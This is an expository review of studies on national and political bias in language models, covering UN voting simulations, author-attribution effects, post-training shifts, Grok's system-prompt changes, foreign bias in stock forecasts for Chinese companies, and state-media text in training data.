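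The result from the other questionnaire deserves less weight. The Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so the questionnaire is not very good at identifying distinctively Chinese values, but the models leaned towards the Americans by much more. A model can also give American answers about divorce and still praise the Chinese government, so these findings are compatible with those of Lim and Röttger.

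### Voting at the United Nations

A model's foreign policy positions can also differ sharply from those of its home government. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. He instructed them to consider only the content and not to represent any country. He then placed the models on the same scale as the member states, using a standard method from international relations:

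Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the position of a country or model in a given year, β is how strongly a resolution separates the two ends of the scale, and ε is random variation. Each resolution has two thresholds, which determine whether Z is a vote against, an abstention or a vote in favour. Resolutions with equal support can have very different values of β, and those that divide countries most clearly along the scale count most towards a model's position.

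For the years since 2001, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and DeepSeek was closest to France. All four models were furthest from the United States. GPT-5 was 0.25 standard deviations from Russia and 2.41 from the United States.

Resolutions tend to contain principles that are easy to agree with, and governments often vote against them for strategic or legal reasons that a reader of the text alone would not consider. For example, the Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against, and all four models supported it. Agreement with Russia's votes therefore does not show that OpenAI has built a pro-Russian model. On a simpler measure of agreement, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to China instead of Russia.

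GPT-5 supported 97.3 percent of all the resolutions and DeepSeek only 37.8 percent, so it is useful to compare each model's own votes on different groups of resolutions. Claude supported 65 percent of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported. Chupilkin's totals imply that it supported about 86 percent of the rest. The equivalent figures are 83 and 92 percent for Gemini, 96 and 98 for GPT-5, and 36 and 39 for DeepSeek. All four models, including DeepSeek, thus supported a smaller share of the resolutions that the United States had opposed, though the difference was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek.

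### The same text from a different author

For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social subjects, including healthcare, the origin of Covid-19 and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement. When the researchers gave no author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and judge. If the models carried the ideologies of their home countries, they should have disagreed more.

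This shows that the models agree on a lot, but they wrote the statements themselves, and they usually write moderate ones. The exception to this agreement was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements averaged only 56 percent.

When the researchers then attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models rated them lower than the unsigned versions. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points. On politics and international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

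Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one of their examples suggests that DeepSeek was marking the author down for departing from Beijing's position. It gave a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence a rating of 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the One-China principle, according to which Taiwan is part of China. When the researchers told it that DeepSeek had written a similar statement, its rating fell from 50 percent to 0 for much the same reason. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements when they were attributed to a Chinese author.

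Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, ran a related experiment with newer models and found a more straightforward penalty. The models scored two dull proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for reporting cyber incidents. Only the government said to support the proposal changed:

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
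| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, score and reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek treated all four supporters alike until it was asked for a reason, and then it penalised China and Russia much as the American models did. This fits the earlier study, in which every rating came with an explanation. But asking for a reason did not always increase the penalty. Gemini's score for proposals with Chinese support rose from 49.9 to 69.2 when it was asked for one.

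The reasons were about trust. Western support counted as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of possible surveillance or hidden motives. This concern has some basis for a shared computer system, since it matters who might get access to the data. But the prompt described the same proposal each time, and a user who asked only for a score would not learn that it partly depended on the supporter. Each average comes from only 20 answers, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

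### What a model's origin includes

A developer's country together influences the text a model is trained on, the staff who build it and the laws they follow, but some of what goes into a model comes from abroad. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English, and Chinese developers, like American ones, need huge amounts of text. Haslett and colleagues also mention reports of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4, which fit the allegation that the company trained it on OpenAI's outputs. If so, the model could have picked up values from those outputs too.

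Some developers start from a foreign model. Silma, one of the two Arab models at the conservative end of Buyl and colleagues' main scale, is built on Google's Gemma. Gemma is related to Gemini, which is near the progressive end. Silma's pre-training was American and only its later training was Saudi, so if the placement is right, that later training and the use of Arabic must account for much of the distance between Silma and Gemini.

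Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this idea directly by comparing seven models before and after post-training. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' names and roles so that neither had a built-in advantage. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China, so 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The four Chinese models scored as follows in English:

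| Model and developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4, Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) moved away from it. Qwen went from near neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so it can't simply have been recalling news about China. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible roughly halved its preference.

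The evidence that models favour their developer's side is good for Qwen but much weaker for models in general. Six out of seven models moved toward their developer's side, but seven tosses of a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, but when it could explain itself in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country. All seven models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese developers have probably trained their models most carefully.

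Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may instead acquire a preference in pre-training, but that a multiple-choice test can't detect it until post-training has taught the model to answer questions. Ceron and colleagues compared models' answers on policy issues with their training documents and found the same leanings soon after pre-training. Both studies could be right, since a model might learn its views on migration from its documents and which side to take in a border dispute from its later training.

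Whichever training stage matters more, a model's country alone is a poor predictor of its judgments. The companies behind Qwen and Yi had to follow the same laws and had access to much the same Chinese text, yet post-training moved their models in opposite directions. Each company used its own example answers and had its own idea of who its customers would be.

### Grok and its owner

Grok is a useful test of how far a model reflects its creators, because Elon Musk's political views are well known. Musk has contrasted Grok with what he calls the "woke" bias of OpenAI's models. Buyl and colleagues found Grok more favourable to national sovereignty than other American models, but they also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ideologically similar to it. In Germani and Spitale's study, Grok 2's answer supported a publicly funded single-payer health system, while the answer from OpenAI's o3-mini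 favoured a mixture of public money and private competition. In March 2025, when Musk was accusing Zelenskyy of wanting a "forever war", Chang and colleagues found that Grok rated Zelenskyy very favourably.

Grok had presumably learned these positions from the same sorts of text as its rivals. The changes users could trace to xAI were the two system prompt instructions of 2025. One dealt with sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The other dealt with media bias and could affect answers about almost anyone in the news.

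These instructions are the clearest evidence that a developer can alter assessments directly. They also suggest that the trained model wasn't already giving the answers their writers wanted. xAI blamed the February change on an employee acting without approval, so it is weak evidence of Musk's wishes. The ratings of Zelenskyy don't show how much such instructions matter, because Chang and colleagues used xAI's programming interface, where the app's system prompt may not apply. Asking the same version of Grok about the same people with and without each published instruction would measure the effect.

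## Missing news coverage and forecasts for Chinese companies

A model can be too optimistic about a company, without any instruction from its developer, if its training text contained the company's good news but not its bad news. Cao and colleagues think this is why ChatGPT forecast higher share prices than DeepSeek for Chinese companies. They test this explanation in several ways in the May 2026 version of their paper, and some of the results support it much better than others.

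### Optimism and accuracy

For each of the 4,978 companies, ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 forecast the share price on December 31, 2024 and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). They also wrote a business description of 150 to 200 words, which was scored for tone using a standard dictionary of positive and negative financial words. According to the developers, ChatGPT's training data ended on June 30, 2024 and DeepSeek's a month later, so neither model should have known the December results.

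ChatGPT's optimism about prices, a gap of 2.415 yuan, extended to the other two tasks. Its earnings forecasts were 0.399 yuan higher on average, or 68 percent of average actual earnings, and its descriptions were more positive by about 0.4 standard deviations. Cao and colleagues call this *foreign bias*: the American model was more optimistic than the Chinese one about Chinese companies. They estimate it with the equation

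Y = α + β × US + γX + δ + ε

where Y is a forecast or tone score, and US is 1 for ChatGPT's answers and 0 for DeepSeek's. X stands for company characteristics such as size and profitability, δ for the industry and ε for whatever is left over. The foreign bias is β. The paper reports that it persists after controlling for company characteristics, but this was bound to happen. Every company appears once for each model, so the characteristics are identical on both sides and β is just the difference between the two averages.

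DeepSeek's price forecasts averaged about 19.5 yuan and ChatGPT's about 22, while the actual average was 19.28. Both models overestimated earnings, with DeepSeek averaging roughly 0.77 yuan and ChatGPT 1.17, against an actual 0.59. Comparing two models only with each other can't detect a bullish bias they share. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines this kind of shared bias.

DeepSeek's price forecasts were close on average, but individual forecasts had large errors in both directions. ChatGPT's typical price error was 1.09 yuan, or 12.3 percent, larger than DeepSeek's. From this, Zhang calculates that DeepSeek's error averaged 8.83 yuan, over 40 percent of the average forecast. The prompt didn't give the current share price, so each model first had to estimate it from its training data. A forecast that the June price would stay the same would probably have been more accurate than either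 model's. The foreign bias in prices may therefore partly reflect a difference in how the two models estimate the current price.

ChatGPT made larger errors even though a rising market should have favored it as the more optimistic model. According to Wang and colleagues' slides, the Shanghai index rose 12.9 percent over the six months and the Shenzhen index rose 17.6 percent.

The earnings errors are harder to believe than the price errors. ChatGPT's earnings errors were on average 1.81 yuan larger than DeepSeek's. The errors of two forecasts of the same number can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves do, and four-fifths of all the earnings forecasts lay between 0.15 and 1.85 yuan, a range of 1.70. The average difference could reach 1.81 only if many forecasts were far off, so the price errors are better evidence that ChatGPT was less accurate.

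### Comparison with home bias

Human investors tend to have a *home bias*, meaning that they put too much of their money into companies from their own country. Zhang points out that foreign bias involves a different comparison, although it sounds like the opposite of home bias. Studies of home bias compare how one investor treats domestic and foreign shares. The equivalent here would be to compare ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese companies with its forecasts for American ones. Cao and colleagues instead compare two models on the same companies.

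ChatGPT's pattern of accuracy resembles that of human analysts. Zhang cites a study of 32 countries in which local analysts forecast companies' earnings more precisely than analysts who lived elsewhere.

American models can favour their own country in other tasks. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT and Gemini recommended American entities far too often, with odds ratios near or above 7, and that DeepSeek did so to a lesser degree. This is compatible with foreign bias because a model recommends names that are common in its training text, while the price it puts on a Chinese company may depend on what that text reported about the company.

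### Measuring the news gap

Chinese companies get very little coverage in the American press. Cao and colleagues counted articles of at least ten sentences from mid-2022 to mid-2024 in two databases, one of Chinese outlets such as Caixin and Securities Times and one that includes The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Reuters. The average company had 26.9 Chinese articles and 1.7 American ones. For negative articles alone, the figures were 14.6 and 0.8.

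Missing those articles could plausibly make a forecast less accurate. *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China* (Tan, Wu and Zhang, 2023) used seven models to extract the tone of Chinese news and found that this tone predicted companies' later share returns.

A *news gap* is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how far coverage of a company is concentrated in one country's press. Let C⁻ and C⁺ be the numbers of negative and positive Chinese articles, and U⁻ and U⁺ the American ones. Then

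negative gap = (C⁻ − U⁻) / (C⁻ + U⁻)

positive gap = (C⁺ − U⁺) / (C⁺ + U⁺)

net gap = [(C⁻ − C⁺) − (U⁻ − U⁺)] / (C⁻ + C⁺ + U⁻ + U⁺)

Suppose a company has 20 negative and 8 positive articles in China, and 1 negative and 2 positive in the United States. Its negative gap is 19/21, or about 0.90, and its positive gap is 6/10, or 0.60. The number of negative articles minus positive ones is 12 in China and −1 in the United States, so the net gap is 13/31, or about 0.42.

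(An appendix to the paper defines the net gap as the negative gap minus the positive one, which would make it 0.30. The published averages fit the formula above better. The average negative and positive gaps are 0.78 and 0.39, so the appendix's version would average 0.39, but the paper reports 0.35.)

These ratios don't account for the amount of news. A company with no negative articles in the United States has a negative gap of +1 whether it has one negative article in China or fifty. At least three-quarters of the companies have a gap of +1, so the negative gap is almost a yes-or-no measure of whether the Chinese press reported bad news that the American press left out.

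### When the missing news is good

Cao and colleagues then let the difference between the models vary with each gap. Their coefficients imply these differences in price forecasts, in yuan, with a plus sign where ChatGPT was higher:

| Measure | Gap of 0 | Gap of +1 | The invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gap | +0.31 | +3.02 | +2.76 |
| Positive gap | +4.43 | −0.69 | +1.36 |
| Net gap | +0.48 | +6.01 | +2.80 |

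ChatGPT is more optimistic than DeepSeek when the bad news is mostly in Chinese, but this gap shrinks and eventually reverses as the good news becomes more concentrated in Chinese. Missing news could explain both patterns, since a model will forecast too high a price if it never learned about a fine, and too low a price if it never learned about a big new contract. If so, an investor can't correct ChatGPT's forecasts by subtracting 2.4 yuan from each, because the right correction depends on what the model missed.

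The reversal is less certain than the trend. Cao and colleagues write that it occurs for both prices and earnings, but by their earnings coefficients, ChatGPT is still 0.30 yuan above DeepSeek when all the good news is Chinese. They don't report whether the −0.69 for prices is distinguishable from zero. They also estimate the effect of each gap in a separate equation. A company whose good and bad news both appeared only in China has a gap of +1 on both measures, so one equation predicts that ChatGPT will be 3 yuan too high relative to DeepSeek and the other predicts that it will be slightly too low. An equation containing both gaps would show which effect is stronger.

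Zhang also asks whether a gap in coverage means that the two countries' media cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently. Counting positive and negative articles can't distinguish these cases. In the last case, ChatGPT would not be missing any facts.

### Companies that both models should know equally well

If missing news causes the bias, it should be smaller wherever the models have similar information. The table gives ChatGPT's average minus DeepSeek's in each of the other tests. An asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

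| Test | Price | Earnings per share | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | +2.42 | +0.40 | +0.11 |
| Chinese companies also listed in the US | +1.68 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| US companies (in dollars) | −0.15* | −0.10* | +0.03* |
| Invented companies | −0.23* | +0.08* | 0.00* |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5 nano in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Forecast for June 30, 2025 | +1.85 | +0.32 | not tested |
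| Web search allowed | +0.53 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80* | +0.02* | +0.01* |

Companies that are also listed in the United States have to publish more in English and get more attention from American journalists and analysts. The bias was about 31 percent smaller for their prices and 55 percent smaller for their earnings, but almost unchanged for tone. The paper doesn't give the number of these companies, but its coefficients imply that they make up about 4 percent of the sample, or about 200 companies. They may well differ from the rest in ways other than news coverage.

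For 5,844 American companies, ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's averages were close on every measure. According to Boing Boing's *Harvard*, Wang attributes this to American financial coverage being "a global commodity", available to developers everywhere. If so, DeepSeek wouldn't have the disadvantage with American companies that ChatGPT has with Chinese ones.

Models with close averages may still differ in how well they handle American information. *ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) tested whether the two models could predict the American stock market from news in The Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT had some success and DeepSeek did worse, which the paper links to ChatGPT's more extensive training in English. Both models received the news text, so the difference must have come from how they processed it.

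In the test with 100 invented companies, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave similar forecasts. The sample was small but large enough to rule out a price difference anywhere near 2.4 yuan. This suggests that ChatGPT did not learn in post-training to be upbeat about anything with a Chinese name, though names can have such an effect, as they did on Qwen in the invented border conflicts of Bladon and Bent.

Zhang asks how companies that don't exist can have the financial data that appear in the analysis. According to the slides, the researchers gave new names to 100 real companies. Zhang is also uneasy about forecasts made without company-specific information. A possible answer is that if both models make similar guesses about unknown companies, the gap between their forecasts for real but obscure ones could arise because DeepSeek's training data included bad news that lowered its forecasts. But the test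 doesn't rule out that ChatGPT's forecasts are optimistic only for companies it has a little information about.

### Changing the prompt or the American model

Prompting in Mandarin reduced the bias by about 37 percent for prices, 38 percent for earnings and 30 percent for tone. Cao and colleagues emphasise that most of the bias remained, so English wording can't be the whole cause. If Mandarin helped ChatGPT recall some bad news, that news must have been in its training text. Mandarin could plausibly have helped, because facts learned in one language barely transferred to another in experiments by Gaber and colleagues. But the Mandarin prompt also told the models to rely on their existing knowledge, and the English prompt did not, so language may not account for the full reduction.

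The two models differ in more than country of origin, since DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model and ChatGPT 4.1 is not. To address this, Cao and colleagues replaced ChatGPT 4.1 with GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, and averaged 50 answers to each question because its temperature can't be set to zero. The price difference fell by about a third and the other two differences by about half, but all three remained. An earlier version of the research found the same bias in OpenAI's o1, according to Boing Boing. All three comparison models are from OpenAI, and DeepSeek R1 is the Chinese model in every test in the May 2026 paper. If R1's forecasts for Chinese companies are unusually pessimistic for a reason specific to that model, every comparison would show a foreign bias.

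The bias also persisted in 12-month forecasts, but the price results in this group of tests only narrowly pass the usual test of significance, which requires a result to be at least 2.2 times its standard error. The price differences for Mandarin, GPT-5 nano and the longer horizon are between 2.26 and 2.36 times theirs, while the earnings results exceed the threshold by much more. Cao and colleagues calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, by treating each of 12 industries as one cluster of related companies, and standard errors tend to be unreliable with so few clusters. They report that two other ways of calculating the errors, one of them clustering by company, led to the same inferences in their analysis of news gaps.

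### Web search

Web search reduced the price gap by 78 percent, the earnings bias by 74 percent and the tone bias by 44 percent. Cao and colleagues interpret this as more evidence that the bias comes from missing information.

There may be a simpler reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price* (Da, Peng and colleagues, 2025) dates DeepSeek's first model for the general public to January 2025, so the searches must have taken place after December 31, 2024. The paper doesn't mention limiting the results to older pages. Without such a limit, either model could have looked up the price it was supposed to forecast, and two models that find the same published price will agree whatever they learned in training. The drop in the tone difference is better evidence, because no website lists the correct tone for a business description.

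### Adding Chinese news to the prompt

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues gave both models the abstracts of all available Chinese articles about a company from June 2022 to June 2024. The bias disappeared on all three measures. ChatGPT's average price forecast fell by about 3.2 yuan, while DeepSeek's changed by only 0.0023 yuan. Giving the models five randomly chosen full articles instead of the abstracts produced very similar results.

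The researchers conclude that negative Chinese news was probably absent from ChatGPT's training text, rather than present but too weak to affect the model's parameters. They argue that if it had been present, what the model had already learned would have competed with the added news, and the bias would have shrunk but not disappeared.

This step is weak because the prompt told the models to evaluate the company "based on the information above", which gave them a reason to set their old impressions aside. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave models 8,868 analyst reports on companies, sometimes with the analyst's rating, sometimes without it and sometimes with a fake one. The models tended to follow whatever rating was included. If an analyst's rating can sway a model, two years of news could override a faint impression as easily as it could fill a gap in the model's knowledge. The result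 fits both explanations, and the Mandarin test gives some reason to prefer the one that Cao and colleagues reject.

The added news also put a lot of Chinese text into the prompt, and a Mandarin prompt had already reduced the bias without any news. When documents disagreed in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models tended to follow Chinese documents over those in several other languages, though not clearly over English ones. Giving the models the same news in English, or Chinese-language news about a different company, would show how much of the effect came from the facts rather than the language.

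The standard errors point to a more serious problem. The researchers cluster them by industry, so they mostly reflect how much an average varies between industries. The standard error of the price difference was 0.72 before the news and 0.77 after it, so the industries still differed about as much. But the standard error of the change was only 0.06, which means that ChatGPT's forecasts fell by close to 3.2 yuan, relative to DeepSeek's, in all the largest industries. If the news had filled particular gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge, its forecasts should have fallen most where they had been most over-optimistic. A nearly uniform drop looks more like a general response to a prompt full of news. Publishing each company's change alongside its news gap would help to settle this.

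It is also odd that DeepSeek's forecasts barely changed in response to the news. Cao and colleagues think the model already had this information. But even if repeated answers had a correlation of 0.99, asking all the questions again would typically move the average forecast by a few hundredths of a yuan, over ten times as much as the news did.

The paper reports that the difference in tone between the models changed by −0.3958 after the news, which is almost certainly wrong. The change should equal the difference after the news minus the difference before it, as it does for prices and earnings. For tone, that is 0.0109 − 0.1113, or about −0.10. The slides of June 16, 2026 repeat the −0.3958 figure. Until the researchers correct or explain it, the before and after differences are safer to use.

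The broader claim, that ChatGPT had less usable information about Chinese companies than DeepSeek did, survives most of these objections. The news gaps, the companies with American listings and the invented companies all support it, and none of that evidence depends on adding text to the prompt. The narrower claim, that the training text was missing, lacks comparable support, although it has been part of the argument from the beginning. The 2025 version, whose abstract Alpha Architect reproduces, covered only prices and "buy" recommendations and concluded that the bias "stems from missing training data". Other papers now repeat this as an established cause, including *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026).

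### Evidence from other models and countries

No direct replication with other American and Chinese models seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest evidence from another setting is a study by Da and colleagues of the reverse case, in which mainland Chinese investors have trouble reading foreign news because the government blocks many foreign websites. The researchers asked Baidu's search engine and two Chinese chatbots about the overseas difficulties of companies with shares in both mainland China and Hong Kong. Baidu returned only Chinese-language pages, and their tone was much more positive than that of the chatbots' answers. Of the websites that the chatbot Kimi used, 47.5 percent were blocked in mainland China.

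Mainland shares in these companies usually cost more than the Hong Kong shares. After the government approved the first chatbots for public use in August 2023, this premium fell by 4.8 percent for companies with a lot of foreign business, relative to similar companies with less. The fall was concentrated among companies with more negative coverage abroad. This fits the idea that missing bad news inflates a valuation, whichever country the news is missing from. But the result covers only 66 companies over a few months, and it is weak evidence about what a model learns in training because Kimi's advantage came from searching the web. Cao and colleagues also report a shift among human analysts, which they treat as only suggestive.

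Gaps in coverage seem to matter for subjects other than companies. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that models' forecasts of armed conflict varied with the amount of media attention a country gets. A basic statistical model that used past conflict records and no country names did as well in neglected countries as elsewhere, which is evidence against the explanation that conflicts there are simply harder to predict. The study can't prove that training data is the cause, because the researchers have no access to it. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors for poorer and less connected countries, but national income explained only 11 to 27 percent of the variation. Both studies concern how well models predict, and neither shows that missing coverage makes them optimistic.

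Two models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to any country's press. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* tested leading models on the same household investment problem for 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice differed between models but hardly changed between countries. A convincing replication of foreign bias would therefore need several American and several Chinese models, to show that the two groups differ from each other by more than the models within each group do.

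It could also include companies about which ChatGPT should have more information than DeepSeek. Zhang suggests Chinese companies under American sanctions, whose troubles with regulators in Washington or Brussels may get fuller coverage in English. If missing news is the cause, DeepSeek's forecasts for those companies should be more optimistic than ChatGPT's.

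## State-controlled media in training data

ChatGPT may have been too optimistic about Chinese companies because it had learned too little from the Chinese press. Learning from that press could cause a different problem on Chinese politics, because the Chinese government writes or selects part of the news that Chinese newspapers print, and other websites copy it.

Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that text from state-controlled media has already made American models more favourable to the Chinese government. They base this on six studies taken together, none of which they consider decisive alone. They found that government text is common in the data that developers use, and that commercial models have learned some of it. Training a small model on such text makes its answers more favourable to the government. Commercial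 models also favour a government more in the language of its own press than in English, as would be expected if the text affected them too.

### Government text in a public dataset

*State-coordinated media* is news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Some of these ran in commercial newspapers. They also collected 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

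The researchers looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that human readers would generally suspect copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. For soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

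Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. A developer who blocked every Chinese ministry and newspaper site would therefore still collect most of this text.

The paper also finds 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but that figure compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. For a fairer comparison, the researchers searched CulturaX for text shared with a similarly sized collection of Wikipedia articles. This gave a ratio of 12, which is still large.

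A match doesn't prove that a page repeats propaganda about a particular event. Chinese officials and journalists use many fixed formulas, so notices about two different meetings can share long phrases. The count also can't include critical articles that censors removed or that nobody dared to write, and their absence may matter as much as the official text. CulturaX is a public dataset, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different documents or filtered them differently.

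### Phrases that commercial models complete

To find out whether commercial models had seen such text, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) the first ten words of each sequence and asked for the rest. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model's ending was a near copy of the real one.

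The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. These percentages don't measure how much of the training text came from the state, because models memorise only a little of what they are trained on, mostly text that recurs often.

Official Chinese prose is full of clichés, so a model might guess the ending of a phrase it had never seen. The researchers tested for this and found that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so guessing probably isn't the explanation. It is harder to tell which source a phrase came from, because a foreign newspaper or a critical essay can quote the same words. The test is good evidence that the phrases were in the training text, but it can't show that they changed any of the model's judgments.

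### Retraining a small model

In the next study, the researchers tested the effect directly by continuing the pre-training of three copies of Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model with very little Chinese in its training text. They trained the first copy on scripted news and the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding state-coordinated ones.

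Each version received 64,000 documents, and the researchers saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave all the copies the same short post-training, almost entirely in English, and then asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the one from the original Llama, which had received only the post-training.

After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text had an effect, but scripted news had the largest. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects in the same years. This difference suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond the effect of Chinese news in general.

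The researchers published some of the answers from before and after the full 64,000 documents:

| Added training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid that separates party and government | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
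| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy become more favourable from one row to the next, but the answers about elections don't. The model trained on ordinary web pages was more flattering than the one trained on unscripted news, and was also wrong about the party system. The 80 percent figure summarises many such comparisons, and no single answer reliably shows the pattern.

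Scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. This fits Gaber and colleagues' finding that knowledge crosses between languages more easily when they share vocabulary. Answers about countries other than China changed much less.

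The result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. It weakened when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in a language can undo part of what the model learned from that language's press.

The 80 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. In the experiment, the scripted articles came last in the model's pre-training, and later text probably influences a model more than earlier text. They also made up all of the added text, while state-coordinated documents made up less than 2 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. A closer test would train two models on the same Chinese web pages, but leave the state-coordinated pages out of one model's data. Waight and colleagues write that training many models from scratch was too expensive.

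### The same question in Chinese and English

If state-coordinated text affects a commercial model mainly in Chinese, the model should favour the Chinese government more when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions such as "Is China a democracy?" in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that reflected more positively on its subject. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries, which is no different from chance.

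With model judges and a larger set of questions, the share was 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher share. As in any paired test, the size of the differences is unknown.

Few users ask a chatbot whether their country is a dictatorship, so the researchers repeated the test with questions people had asked. They used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese prompts again drew the more favourable answers.

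The researchers estimate that 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. They read 98 of those, and in 46 the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. In another 29, the user asked for information or an opinion, for example on how to evaluate the former premier Li Keqiang. The test shows that the researchers' own questions didn't create the pattern, but it can't show whether any reader noticed it or changed their mind.

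### Thirty-seven countries

China's press could differ from others in many ways, so Waight and colleagues' last study covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. Each country's own press should supply much of the text about its politics in that language. The researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models about 134 questions per country on its leaders, institutions and political system, in the national language and in English. They then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

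The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

To test whether models are simply more polite in some languages than in others, such as in Turkmen than in Norwegian, the researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Press freedom generally did not predict these answers, though models were somewhat more favourable towards China in the languages of less free countries. The main result held with other measures of media freedom. It also mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

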